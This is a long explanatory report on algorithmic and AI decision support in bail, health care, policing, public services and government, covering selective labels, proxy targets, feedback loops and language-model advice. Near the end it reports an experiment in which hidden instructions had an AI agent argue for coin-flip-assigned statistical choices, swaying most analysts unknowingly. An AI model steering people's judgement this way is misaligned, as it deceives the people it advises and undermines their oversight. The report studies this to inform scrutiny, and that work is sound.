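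Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The researchers therefore also counted cancers found between screenings, which are often the dangerous ones. These were 12% less common with AI, though the difference could be due to chance. Radiologists made the final decisions throughout, so the trial supports using the software in that way. It didn't test what would happen if they accepted every output.

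### Outcomes that nobody can see

A screening programme can follow up women whose scans looked clear to find out whether the radiologists missed anything, but a court can't find out whether the people it detained would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, where the decisions being studied determine which outcomes can be observed.

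Suppose a judge and an algorithm each consider the same 100 people, and each would release 70. They agree about 60 of the releases. (The numbers are invented.)

| Who would release them | People | Missed court or were arrested again |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm | 60 | 9 |
| Only the judge | 10 | 5 |
| Only the algorithm | 10 | Unknown |
| Neither | 20 | Unknown |

Of the 70 people the judge released, 14 got into trouble, or 20%. The algorithm's rate depends on how ten people it would have released, but the judge kept in jail, would have behaved. Its rate would be about 13% (9 out of 70) if all ten had stayed out of trouble and about 27% (19 out of 70) if none had. The algorithm could be much better than the judge or much worse, and collecting more cases of the same kind wouldn't show which.

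The uncertainty is just as serious with real data. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Under assumptions ranging from the most to the least favourable about everyone in detention, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Researchers can narrow this range if courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges then see similar people, so the behavior of people released by lenient judges is evidence of how some of the people detained by strict judges would have behaved. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used this method in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* to study bail in New York City. Their simulation suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population, as Stevenson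 and Doleac report. But the simulation replaced the judge with the algorithm, whereas real courts give judges a score and let them decide.

Angelova and colleagues studied what judges did with an algorithm's score. For each judge, they compared the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again with the share the algorithm would have had if it had released the same proportion of people. Matching the release rate makes the comparison fair to lenient judges. A judge who releases only the safest tenth of defendants will have few who miss court or are arrested again, but that doesn't make the judge good at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

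By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm consistently enough that the researchers don't attribute it to luck.

### Why the comparisons disagree

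The Dane County trial seems to suggest the opposite. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases and found that the PSA's recommendations alone would have been less accurate than the judge's decisions. In particular, the tool would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved without it. Seeing the PSA raised the judge's agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5% but did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate.

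Random assignment in this trial offers another way around selective labels. Cases with and without the PSA were alike on average, so both groups should have contained about the same proportion of people who would behave if released. Suppose the groups were the same size and the judge released ten more well-behaved people in one of them. The judge must then have made about ten fewer unnecessary demands for bail in that group. Researchers can calculate this difference without knowing the total number of unnecessary demands in either group. They can only work out a range for the PSA's own error rate, because no court in the trial relied on the PSA alone.

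The two studies used different thresholds, which helps reconcile their findings. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as Dane County had set them up, which tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's threshold to match how many people each judge released. Software can rank people by risk better than a judge and still make worse decisions if someone sets its threshold badly.

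The tools also differed in quality. The city that Angelova and colleagues studied had built its own score, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. Danser and colleagues report that people with high and low PSA scores in Dane County missed court at surprisingly similar rates. They also estimate that bail affected the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested, so even a judge who always followed a much better score could have changed little by adjusting bail.

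Researchers also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac argue that studies such as Kleinberg's may overstate judges' errors, because a judge who spares a 19-year-old may know the risk is high and still think jail is wrong. The objection is strong for sentencing, where the law allows judges to pursue several aims. It is weaker for bail in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, where judges may consider only the risk of misconduct. The results there were also similar across defendants' age groups. Some of those judges may still have been pursuing other aims, in which case they were departing from their legal instructions but not necessarily predicting badly.

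People have also overstated the case against algorithms. COMPAS, the score at issue in *State v. Loomis*, is a commercial measure of the risk of reoffending. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked people recruited online to read short descriptions of defendants from a Florida county and predict who would reoffend within two years. Pooled in groups, their answers were right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well.

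When Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), they got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when the researchers didn't tell participants after each case whether they had been right. Dressel and Farid's finding still gives good reason to doubt that a complicated commercial score is more useful than a simple formula, but little reason to expect untrained people to match a formula in a real court, where nobody tells them after each case whether they were right.

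### What makes a departure worthwhile

A person who overrides an algorithm's score needs to know something useful that the algorithm doesn't. Angelova and colleagues found that the best and worst judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but differed in how they used information it lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

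Extra information can also distract judges. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the worse judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. This did not measurably reduce misconduct. The better and worse judges had similar years of experience, so seniority wouldn't tell them apart, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

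The Harris County study gives concrete examples of what a database can miss. Manchanda and colleagues looked for rulings that didn't fit any simple rule that described the magistrate's other decisions well. Depending on the magistrate, these made up 2% to 33% of cases. The researchers then read the hearing records and arrest paperwork for a sample of them. Every ruling in the sample had one of three explanations: a mistake in the data, charges in another county that the data left out, or details of the case that came up at the hearing. Software working from the same database would have missed all of this. However, the study didn't follow the defendants afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the magistrates used the extra facts well.

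A child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides better evidence that people can catch a wrong score. Its workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to display some incorrect scores. In a study that Lee and colleagues review, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The workers could compare the score with the call itself and with family records.

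Hotline workers in the same county also reduced a racial gap. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022), as cited by Lee and colleagues, found that relying on the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges' departures widened the gap. A smaller gap doesn't show that the county investigated the right families, however. Researchers would need to know how children fared in families nobody visited to establish that, and those outcomes are also partly hidden.

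Time probably matters because professionals need a chance to obtain private information before they can use it. None of these field studies varied how long people had, so the evidence is indirect. Utah's judges worked from a file that included a paragraph or two from the police about the arrest, and nobody spoke for the defendant. They had less to add to the score than a judge at a hearing, but they still rejected most of its recommendations for release. Having little information evidently didn't make them defer to the score, though it may have made their departures from it worse.

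Professionals also need the authority to act on what they know. The admissions officers had full authority, and the university expected them to use it. NaviHealth's case managers formally had authority, but their targets discouraged them from using it. Australia's aged-care assessors had none. Much of the field evidence that professionals resist scores comes from judges and admissions officers, who are unusually independent. It is weak evidence of how a junior claims officer would act when a manager counts overrides.

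Finally, people need to find out whether they were right to depart from the score, and most of these jobs give them distorted feedback. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but never learns that a detained one would have caused no trouble. Someone who learned only from this feedback would become steadily harsher. Admissions officers can see how their admitted students do, but not how the applicants they rejected would have done. Radiologists get better feedback because a cancer they missed is usually found eventually, though they learn of it only if the hospital traces it back to the original scan and tells them.

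Courts could give judges fairer feedback by using researchers' methods of correcting for selective labels. They would need enough cases assigned more or less at random to estimate how each judge's overrides compared with the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on overrides will suit every judge. In the city they studied, a ban on overrides would have improved accuracy, at existing release rates, for the 90% of judges whose overrides did worse than the algorithm. But it would also have stopped the other 10% from making decisions that were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm's.

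## How can an accurate prediction lead to bad decisions?

An institution can predict very well and still decide badly, though studies that compare judges with algorithms mostly measure which predicts better. The institution may be predicting the wrong thing, or its decisions may change the outcomes it is trying to predict. A harmful decision can even make the prediction come true, so the system looks more accurate after doing damage than before.

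### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to those with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one widely used product. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the paper, the health system in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and referred those above the 55th for further consideration.

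The programme was for people with serious health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Insurers record costs carefully and sick people usually cost more, so cost is a tempting proxy for need. However, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Among those rated very high-risk, they had 26.3% more chronic illnesses, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

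The software was good at predicting costs. It was equally accurate for Black and white patients, as a later study of bias in health data points out (*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*). Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. A perfect forecast of next year's costs would rank the first person well above the second, and checking it against next year's bills would reveal no error. Making the forecast more accurate wouldn't help the second person.

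Changing the target helped. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a replacement. A version that also predicted the number of chronic illnesses reduced the bias by 84%, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights* (Chicago Booth gives 86%). But the new target is still a proxy. Medical records list diabetes only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so people who rarely see a doctor may still look healthier than they are.

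### The case against predicting individuals' futures

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that "predictive optimisation" systems have faults that better engineering can't easily remove. They use the term for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future, then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS, the reoffending score, is an example, but Robodebt isn't, because it applied a fixed rule to past income.

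Developers usually promise that such systems will be accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues give seven reasons to doubt it:

- A good prediction doesn't tell anyone what to do. A college may correctly predict that two students will drop out, but if one is moving to another city and the other is failing, tutoring can help only the second.
- The target differs from what the institution cares about. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data record who was arrested, which also depends on where the police patrol.
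- The training data come from different people. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind the tool, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.
- Some outcomes are hard to predict by any method. Developers also overstate what they have achieved. Epic, a hospital software company, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, but a 2021 study found 0.63, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.
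- Error rates differ between groups. If two groups have different base rates, a system whose scores mean the same thing in both can't also give them equal false-positive rates.
- A proper way to contest decisions is expensive. The institution must explain the model, show people their data and review their appeals, which uses up much of what it saved through automation.
- People adapt to the score. One proposal would have allocated donor kidneys by how long each patient was likely to live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance, which gave them less reason to look after their kidneys.

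To test how widely these objections apply, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages and found 47 possible examples of predictive optimisation. They picked eight with serious consequences and found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight. They conclude that people should presume such a system illegitimate until its developer has answered all seven objections.

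That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. In most of the 56 combinations of system and objection, the evidence was partial or circumstantial, often because the company had published little. The researchers also chose the eight systems for their importance rather than at random. The review gives good reason to raise all seven objections to any new system, but it doesn't show that a new system will fail.

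Human decision-makers share many of these faults. A judge setting bail predicts the future from limited information, may treat an arrest record as a measure of crime, and can't easily explain a hunch. Bail changes a defendant's prospects the same way whether a judge or a formula chose the amount. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that officials often write crude rules and never test them. But as *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out, institutions already guard against officials' failings by making them give reasons, so the difficulty of explaining human decisions doesn't justify using opaque software.

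Comparing the system with human decision-makers is a good reply to critics who would have a person make the same prediction, but a weaker one if the institution could stop predicting. Wang and colleagues suggest several alternatives, including deciding by published categories such as age, holding lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard, and offering practical help such as getting defendants to court. These have drawbacks too. A lottery ignores any useful information in a prediction, and Wang and colleagues think it may be unsuitable for bail. It is reasonable to make developers justify a system that can take away people's liberty, but often no one has had to justify the procedure it replaces.

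In the admissions experiment, officers weren't swayed by which of two models' scores they saw. This addresses the worry that an arbitrary choice of model decides who gets in, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't settle the matter. Both models had learned from past admissions and could have reproduced the same long-standing disadvantages.

### Ranking people for scarce services

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues have argued that some policy problems require only a prediction. Their example is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the rain, so a weather forecast is enough to decide. Wang and colleagues found no such problem among the systems they studied. A housing agency, for example, would also need to know whom its help would benefit, because the person most likely to become homeless may need something the agency doesn't offer.

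Predicting each person's need may not be the best way to get aid to those who need it. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) builds on a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues that compares ranking individuals with giving aid to whole units, such as neighbourhoods. In that model, ranking individuals does better only when inequality between the units is low and the budget is high. If most poor families live in a few neighbourhoods, an agency can reach them by helping everyone there.

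The effects of even a perfectly accurate ranking depend on how much there is to share out. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares strict ranking, where an agency serves everyone in the most urgent category before anyone in the next, with fixed shares, where each category gets a set proportion of the places.

In this invented example, 200 families need housing, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. The most urgent category contains 50 families, all from group A, and a second category contains the other 150. The urgent category gets a fixed 40% of places, and the second gets the other 60%. The table shows the share of each group that gets housing.

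| Places available | Strict ranking: A | Strict ranking: B | Fixed shares: A | Fixed shares: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 75% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 65 | 55% | 10% | 39% | 26% |
| 53 | 51% | 2% | 32% | 21% |

With 125 places, strict ranking and fixed shares give the same result. With 53, a family in group A is about 25 times as likely to get housing as a family in group B under strict ranking, but still 1.5 times as likely under fixed shares. The ratio under strict ranking grows without limit as the number of places falls towards 50. Moon and Guha prove that strict ranking can make such ratios arbitrarily large as resources shrink.

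This doesn't make fixed shares fairer. With 53 places, they leave about 29 of the 50 most urgent families without housing, while about 32 less urgent families get it. Strict ranking is easy to defend if the categories reflect need, but it makes mistakes in the categories more harmful as the budget falls. If group B was in the lower category only because of a bad proxy, as with Black patients in the health-cost study, a budget cut would shut it out almost completely. A test of the ranking's accuracy can't show this, because it leaves out the budget. Moon and Guha are responding to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), who called for evaluating such systems as policies, in the conditions where agencies use them. Moon and Guha's results come from a mathematical model and don't measure what happened at any agency.

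### When a prediction changes the outcome

A bank predicts that an applicant may default on a loan, so it charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the predicted outcome. Traffic forecasts are performative because drivers avoid roads that are forecast to be busy.

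Institutions usually notice performativity as a drop in accuracy, and respond by retraining the model on newer data. But the older model's use has already shaped those data. Perdomo and colleagues write the process as

θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], where *Z* is drawn from *D*(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the settings of the model now in use, and *D*(θₜ) is the range of cases and outcomes that appear when the institution uses it. *Z* is one such case with its outcome, ℓ measures the model's error on that case, and E is the average over all cases. "Arg min" means the settings that make this average smallest. Each new model is therefore the best fit to cases and outcomes that the last model helped to produce.

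Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles down if ε < γ/β:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. It limits how far the cases and outcomes can shift when the settings change by a given amount.
- γ is the strong convexity of the error. It sets a minimum on how sharply the error curves upwards as the settings move away from their best values. If γ is large, the data clearly favour one group of settings, and a small shift in the data won't move the best ones far.
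- β is the smoothness of the error. It limits how fast the slope of the error can change when the settings or the data change. If β is small, a shift in the data has only a weak pull on the best settings.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the final settings by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, the distance at least halves each time, and less than a thousandth of it remains after ten rounds. If εβ/γ is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic on one road could send every driver elsewhere, so that the next forecast predicts light traffic there and everyone returns.

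The settings that retraining settles on are called a stable point. A model at a stable point is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining it again changes nothing. This is convenient for the institution, but the decisions may still be bad. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to illustrate the difference between a stable model and the most accurate one, and the same arithmetic applies to loans.

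Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bank has two equally large groups of loan applicants. If everyone got the same loan terms, 70% of the riskier group and 30% of the safer group would default. But the bank charges more interest when it predicts a higher risk, which adds a quarter of a percentage point to the actual default rate for every point the prediction is above 50%. Predictions below 50% lower the default rate in the same way, through cheaper loans. The bank first predicts that 70% of the riskier group will default, and 75% do. It retrains its model and predicts 75%, and 76.25% default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates both settle at about 76.7%.

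| Model | Prediction for riskier group | Actual default rate | Average squared error, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions don't affect loan terms | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Stable point | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Lowest possible error | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

At the stable point the predictions are exactly right, and the bank sees nothing in its records to suggest a problem. Yet nearly 7 in every 100 riskier borrowers default because of the terms the bank gave them. The model with the lowest error is even worse for them because it exaggerates their risk, which pushes more of them into default and makes the outcome easier to predict. The safer borrowers gain as much as the riskier ones lose, so the overall default rate stays the same, but the gap between the groups widens.

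Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, stable models and the most accurate ones have nearly the same settings. That reassures a bank that cares only about forecasting, but it doesn't help borrowers, because the formula counts only prediction errors. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) point out in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* that the framework also leaves out the case in which nobody uses the system, so it can't describe the system's effect.

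### Patrols that find what the records predict

Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal crime, but by chance the police have recorded 11 offences in North and 9 in South. Their software always sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and the patrol logs 10 offences a day wherever it goes. After 30 days, the police have recorded 311 offences in North and 9 in South. The software's forecast that North would have more recorded crime was correct every day.

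*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a less extreme rule, in which each district's chance of getting the patrol equals its share of the records. If the districts have equal crime, their shares eventually settle at a level that depends on the starting records and on luck, so the police would never learn that the districts are alike. If North starts with 11 records and the other district with 9, the paper's formula gives North an average long-run share of 55%, though in any one city it could easily end up anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

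An automated system can correctly detect a small difference and respond to it out of proportion. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in another, the software that assigns patrols eventually sends all of them to the second. It has correctly identified the district with more crime, but that district has only about 52% of the total.

Offences that residents report don't depend on where the patrol goes. Adding them to the data reduces the error but doesn't remove it if the software also learns from what patrols find. A system that uses burglary reports should therefore be less vulnerable to this error than one that uses drug arrests.

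Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the records before the software learns from them. If police spend 90% of their time in one district, the filter should discard 90% of the offences they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. They tested this in simulations of a simplified model, using data from Oakland, California. The busier of two districts should have received 56.7% of patrols. When the model learned only from what patrols found, without the filter, it eventually sent every patrol to that district. With the filter, the district's share appeared to settle at about 56.7%.

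The analysis assumes that recorded offences otherwise reflect the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues call this assumption generous and warn that the remedy might fail if it doesn't hold. The model also leaves out any deterrent effect of patrols, which might reduce offences in the heavily patrolled district and partly counteract the loop.

### Patients who do badly without treatment

In medicine, a prediction can come true because doctors act on it by withholding treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It uses a model to treat only the patients with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the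 hospital stops treating them. But these are the patients radiotherapy would have helped, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

To calculate the effect on accuracy, suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours.

| Policy | Alive after six months: fast-growing | Alive after six months: slow-growing | Model's AUC |
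|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 40 | 70 | 0.65 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 20 | 70 | 0.75 |

Under the new policy, twenty more patients die within six months, but the model better distinguishes those who will survive from those who won't. A hospital that judged the policy by the model's AUC, which measures this ability, would consider the policy a success.

A hospital might also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that helps patients. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors give them effective drugs, fewer of them will have one, and the model's AUC may fall as a result.

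Checking calibration, or comparing predicted percentages with actual ones, can reveal that something has changed. In the example, the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the simple setting they study, a model can stay calibrated after doctors start using it only if the doctors treat everyone as before or the changes in treatment make no difference to outcomes. A useful model should therefore lose some calibration. But if the hospital responds by retraining the model, the new version will predict 20%, the hospital will still withhold treatment, and the predictions will be correct again. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point.

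The proofs cover a model that divides patients into two groups, in a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1. Doctors do use predictions to decide whom to treat. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer helps them avoid burdensome treatment for patients who are likely to do badly. This doesn't show that the score has harmed anyone, because the treatment may be futile for those patients.

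A model's predictions can also reflect the good care that past patients received. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm for predicting hospital readmission that rated patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals had been more likely to put them in intensive care, where they received better treatment. If a hospital gave these patients less care because of their low scores, it would take away the treatment that had kept them safe.

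### Finding loops in systems already in use

The evidence for complete feedback loops comes mainly from mathematics and simulation. Ensign and colleagues used real crime records but simulated the patrols. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit data with simulated reactions from borrowers, and van Amsterdam and colleagues used hypothetical patients. The health-cost study examined a system in use, but it found a bad prediction target, which can do harm without a feedback loop.

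Some field evidence supports individual steps in a feedback loop. Wang and colleagues cite research by Gupta and colleagues (2016) that higher bail can make reoffending more likely, so a court that sets bail by predicted risk may help cause the reoffending it expects. The effect probably varies a lot between places, since bail seemed to change few people's behaviour in Dane County. These findings make feedback loops plausible but don't show how common or strong they are.

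Routine monitoring may not detect bad decisions based on accurate predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from US and European medicines regulators on monitoring medical AI concentrated on predictive performance, which can improve while patients do worse. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) examines how to recognise shifts in data caused by a model's own predictions. A hospital that found such a shift still wouldn't know whether its patients were better off.

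Random exploration provides better evidence. The police in the two-district example could toss a coin on one day in ten to decide where the patrol goes, and keep a separate count for those days. Over 300 days, each district would get about 15 random visits and about 150 recorded offences, which would show that crime was equal. On the other 270 days, the patrol would record 2,700 offences in North and none in South. Filtering the records couldn't replace the random visits, because without them the patrol would never go to South and would record no offences there.

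A bank could offer standard terms to a random sample of applicants, whatever their scores. If 70% of the riskier applicants defaulted on those terms, compared with 76.7% on the bank's usual terms for them, the bank would know how much its pricing contributed to defaults. Randomly releasing or approving some people whom a system would normally reject also helps with selective labels, the problem that outcomes are known only for people who were released or approved.

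For hospitals, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial in which a randomly chosen group of clinicians gets the model, and outcomes for all their patients are compared with outcomes for all the other clinicians' patients. Comparing results before and after a hospital adopts a model is easier but less reliable, because other treatments and policies may have changed at the same time.

The risk of gathering this knowledge depends on the decision. The police risk little by making an occasional random patrol, but a child-protection agency can't leave a serious report of abuse to chance. It could randomise only among cases close to its threshold, where it is least sure what to do. That would be easier to justify, but the agency would learn nothing about families with very low scores, whom it hardly ever visits.

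## What changes when a language model advises on the decision?

Developers build bail-scoring software for one kind of decision, so researchers can look up what a score is supposed to predict and compare that with what happened. But an official can paste a case file into a language model, ask what to do and get a page of advice within seconds, even if nobody has tested the model on that kind of case.

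### Advice in place of a score

A language model's advice comes with reasons, which an official can check against the file and, if they are sound, use in the letter to the claimant. This is an advantage over a bare score, such as 7 out of 10, which gives the official no reasons to check. But a model can write equally fluent reasons for a bad recommendation, and an official in a hurry can copy those into the record just as easily.

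A language model can also give different advice on the same case, whereas a conventional scoring model gives the same score whenever it gets the same data. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and its answer also depends on how the official words the question. "Is there any reason to doubt this claim?" can lead the model to list doubts even about an honest claimant, while "Does this claimant meet the rules?" is more likely to produce a comparison with the rules. If every caseworker writes their own question, claimants may get different treatment depending on which caseworker asked.

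Usually no one has measured the model's error rate on the task either. Companies that make language models publish their results on general tests, which don't measure how often a model misreads a housing application. An agency could find out by running the model on a few hundred old cases with known answers. It would have to repeat this test whenever someone changed the instructions or the company updated the model, and retesting is easy to put off when the tool already seems to work.

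A model's stated reasons may also have little to do with what produced its answer. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Hidden instructions told an AI agent to take a side, chosen by coin flip, on several questions of statistical method. The agent gave respectable statistical arguments for whichever side it was assigned. An analyst could have checked every argument, found nothing wrong, and still not known why the agent preferred that side.

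### Deciding before the decision

A model's summary can determine the outcome of a case before the official starts to think about it. Suppose a model condenses a 60-page disability claim to half a page and leaves out a specialist's letter. The official can weigh everything in the summary carefully and still get the case wrong. Nothing in the summary looks mistaken, and even experienced professionals find such errors of omission hard to catch.

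Shortlists narrow the choice of job applicants in the same way. A draft also determines most of what the final version will discuss, because it is much easier to correct a paragraph than to notice that one is missing. The Blaze's *Even if you don't choose to use AI* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a similar narrowing in AI research tools, which search the web, rank the results and condense them into a report that someone can skim in four minutes.

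Junior staff have always summarised files for senior ones, and they leave things out too. But a manager learns which juniors are careless and can ask them what they skipped. When a model writes the summary, the manager may not even know that it did.

### Contracts marked "munchable"

In 2025 the Trump administration was preparing to cancel contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care to veterans. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, worked at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office. He quickly built a tool that used language models to find contracts Veterans Affairs could do without and label them "munchable". The investigative newsroom ProPublica examined the code and reported on it that June.

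The tool's policy was a set of instructions in ordinary English. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's reporting, reproduces some of them. The model was instructed to spare medical-record systems and other health technology that directly supported patient care. The rule was written down, but a lot depended on how the model interpreted "directly". A second ProPublica article shows that it marked a contract for internet data services as "munchable" on the grounds that the work was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". It also flagged many audit and compliance contracts, despite instructions not to. In its explanation for one of these verdicts, the model described the work as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing".

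Another contract paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely. According to emptywheel's *ProPublica Explains How DOGE's AI Cut Support for Veterans Care*, the model's explanation began "Without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures" and then assumed the contract was for administrative support. The contract described the lifts as critical safety devices. The tool in effect defaulted to cancellation for anything it couldn't classify, but someone who read only the explanation might mistake this default for a finding about the contract.

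The tool also got basic facts wrong. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone who sorted the list by price should have noticed that many identical values, which added up to more than $34 billion.

It is hard to say how much damage the tool did. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and the department cancelled about 600 in total, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. ProPublica could confirm only that the department cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts. Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody should simply run the code and do what it said. A rough first sort of thousands of contracts could save staff a lot of reading if they then checked the results. But because officials had not disclosed the model's role, the companies and hospitals affected had no reason to ask whether it had misread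 a contract. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that the department's "stonewalling" left no grounds for confidence that anyone had checked properly. Two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

### The match that never happened

In November 2025 the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham without its supporters in the ground. Before the match, West Midlands Police had sent a report on the risk of disorder to Birmingham City Council's Safety Advisory Group, which was considering whether to keep the visiting fans out. The report cited an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham United that had never taken place.

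MPs asked the police where the match had come from. Chief Constable Craig Guildford first blamed "social media scraping", The JC reported. On 6 January 2026 he told Parliament's Home Affairs Committee "We do not use AI" and said that an officer had "basically Googled" the club's earlier matches, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. Later that month he wrote to the committee's chair to apologise. The match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built on language models. In the letter, quoted by PC Gamer, Guildford said that he and an assistant chief constable had believed until the previous Friday that the officer had used only Google.

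Someone used Copilot to look up a fact, but nobody asked it whether to ban the fans. The fact went into a police report and from then on counted as police intelligence. Members of the advisory group could not have known to treat that line differently from the rest, and if Guildford's account is right, even the chief constable didn't know.

The ban might well have gone ahead without the false match. Guildford called it one element in a document of eight or nine pages and stood by the report's main points. Critics accused the force of exaggerating the threat to justify keeping the fans out, and Dutch authorities disputed its account of unrest in Amsterdam. If the critics are right, the police used Copilot's error to support a conclusion they already favoured, and the software didn't steer them. But in February 2026, after the affair had forced Guildford out of the job, the committee reported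 that Copilot had led to other inaccurate claims in the force's case for the ban, according to *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026).

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Cases like these can't show what officials would have decided without the model. The trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues allows that comparison, at least for one task, because a coin flip determined the advice. It included 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to identify causes. Fifty used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 11 chose to work without an agent, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*.

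The analysts had to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand it or close it. To do this, they made four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had to argue honestly, leave the data unchanged and concede if the evidence clearly went against its option. The table combines the list of options from Turner (2026), *AI advice and expert judgment*, with the results for each decision from Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

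| Decision | The two options | Analysts who took the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per dollar of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Every farm equally, or by how much it produces | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Their levels of productivity, or how those levels changed over time | 82% |
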